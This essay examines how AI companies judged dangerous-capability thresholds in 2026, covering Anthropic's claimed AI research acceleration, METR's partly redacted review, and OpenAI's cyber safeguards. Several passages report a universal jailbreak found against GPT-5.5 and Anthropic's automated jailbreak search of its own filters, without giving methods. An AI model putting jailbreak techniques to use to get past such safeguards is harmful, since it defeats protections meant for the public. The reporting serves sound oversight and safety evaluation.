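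OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capability. In UK AISI's later tests, Astra solved the Zero Energy network in every run it completed, which suggests that OpenAI was right not to wait for stronger proof.

A precautionary rating protects people if testers have underestimated a model, but it gives less information about what the model can do. Outsiders could not tell from the rating alone whether Claude Opus 4 was well below Anthropic's threshold or just above it. Precaution is also easier when the company already has a suitable safeguard. A filter for questions about pathogens affects few ordinary users, but if a company concludes that AI is speeding up its own research dangerously fast, the obvious response is to slow that research down.

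### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast the company itself is progressing. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for its models to improve, or be expected to improve, as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

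Doubling productivity is different from doubling progress, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

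Estimates of how much AI raises productivity are hard to trust. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The essay calls this very unlikely.

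METR (2026) raised a similar objection in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

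In its August report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that most of the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, though it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

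METR calculated that one indicator in the unpublished report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

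### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR published a broader investigation on 5 November. It drew on about 11 weeks of data and interviews, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

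The interval includes two, so the benchmark trend alone does not show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Rodriguez in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

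Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress. If the pace exactly doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added 0.8 of the old pace. On this simple reckoning, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which is less than a doubling, but its 80% share would clearly be enough to meet the requirement.

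A capability test could not have settled these questions, because it measures what one model can do on a fixed set of tasks, while the threshold concerns how fast a series of models is improving and why. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for three unreleased models and data on training computation, staff numbers and the efficiency of its methods. The unreleased models extend the trend beyond the public ones, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in a recent Haiku system card, to 1.9.

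Company data have their own weaknesses. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that Anthropic's speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Earlier measurements may also have understated progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. And the speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. METR suggests Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than they did.

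The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scores partly reflect the size of Claude Mythos's training run, which was much larger than its predecessors'. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and if that jump is treated separately, he says, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores are only the part of the analysis Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR said the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but Ord and other outsiders cannot examine that evidence.

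METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

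### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November, five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

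A good reason to allow a decision based on expectations is that a benchmark trend shows faster research only after that research has produced better models, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a decision based on forecasts is even harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts of how future models would perform. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

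It is also unclear what the decision will change. Anthropic's policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models inside the company. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

### Why the argument moves to safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer must argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that capability. Evaluators then have to test the whole system, including its filters, monitoring and rules about who may use it.

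OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 to refuse worrying cyber requests unless they came from users the company had vetted. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test that version before the release.

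As with capability tests, a failed jailbreak attempt doesn't rule out a method the testers missed. After a fix, testers therefore need to look for new jailbreaks as well as retry the old one.

Automation may let developers search more widely for ways around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. This is a demanding comparison because hundreds of people take part, but a state might employ better attackers.

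### Too lax or too cautious?

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that GPT-5.5's safeguards might be good enough, but objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word for it. He thinks no AI company should make the final decision about whether to release its own model. He argues that outside testing has limited value if the testers can't check the final system and the company has no duty to listen to them.

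Other critics worry that companies will reinterpret their thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He wants companies to honour thresholds as written, even when they think a case should not count. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic's rewritten policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing reckless.

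Anthropic responds to the complaint about flexibility by arguing that a company gains little by stopping alone while its competitors continue. This is a reasonable argument against pausing in some circumstances, but it is irrelevant to whether a company should say clearly when it has crossed a threshold.

Some people think the companies are too cautious or exaggerate the danger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump have opposed calls for AI companies to slow down. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. Companies do stand to gain from appearing uniquely responsible. But UK AISI independently tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities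 a few months later.

A stronger objection is that restrictions can keep a model from defenders. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview in spring 2026, while CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly had no access. A company can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders access, as OpenAI does, but it then has to decide whom to trust.

Governments could take over some of these decisions or at least check them. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then get METR's full report of about 100 pages without publishing the details that Anthropic fears would help its competitors.
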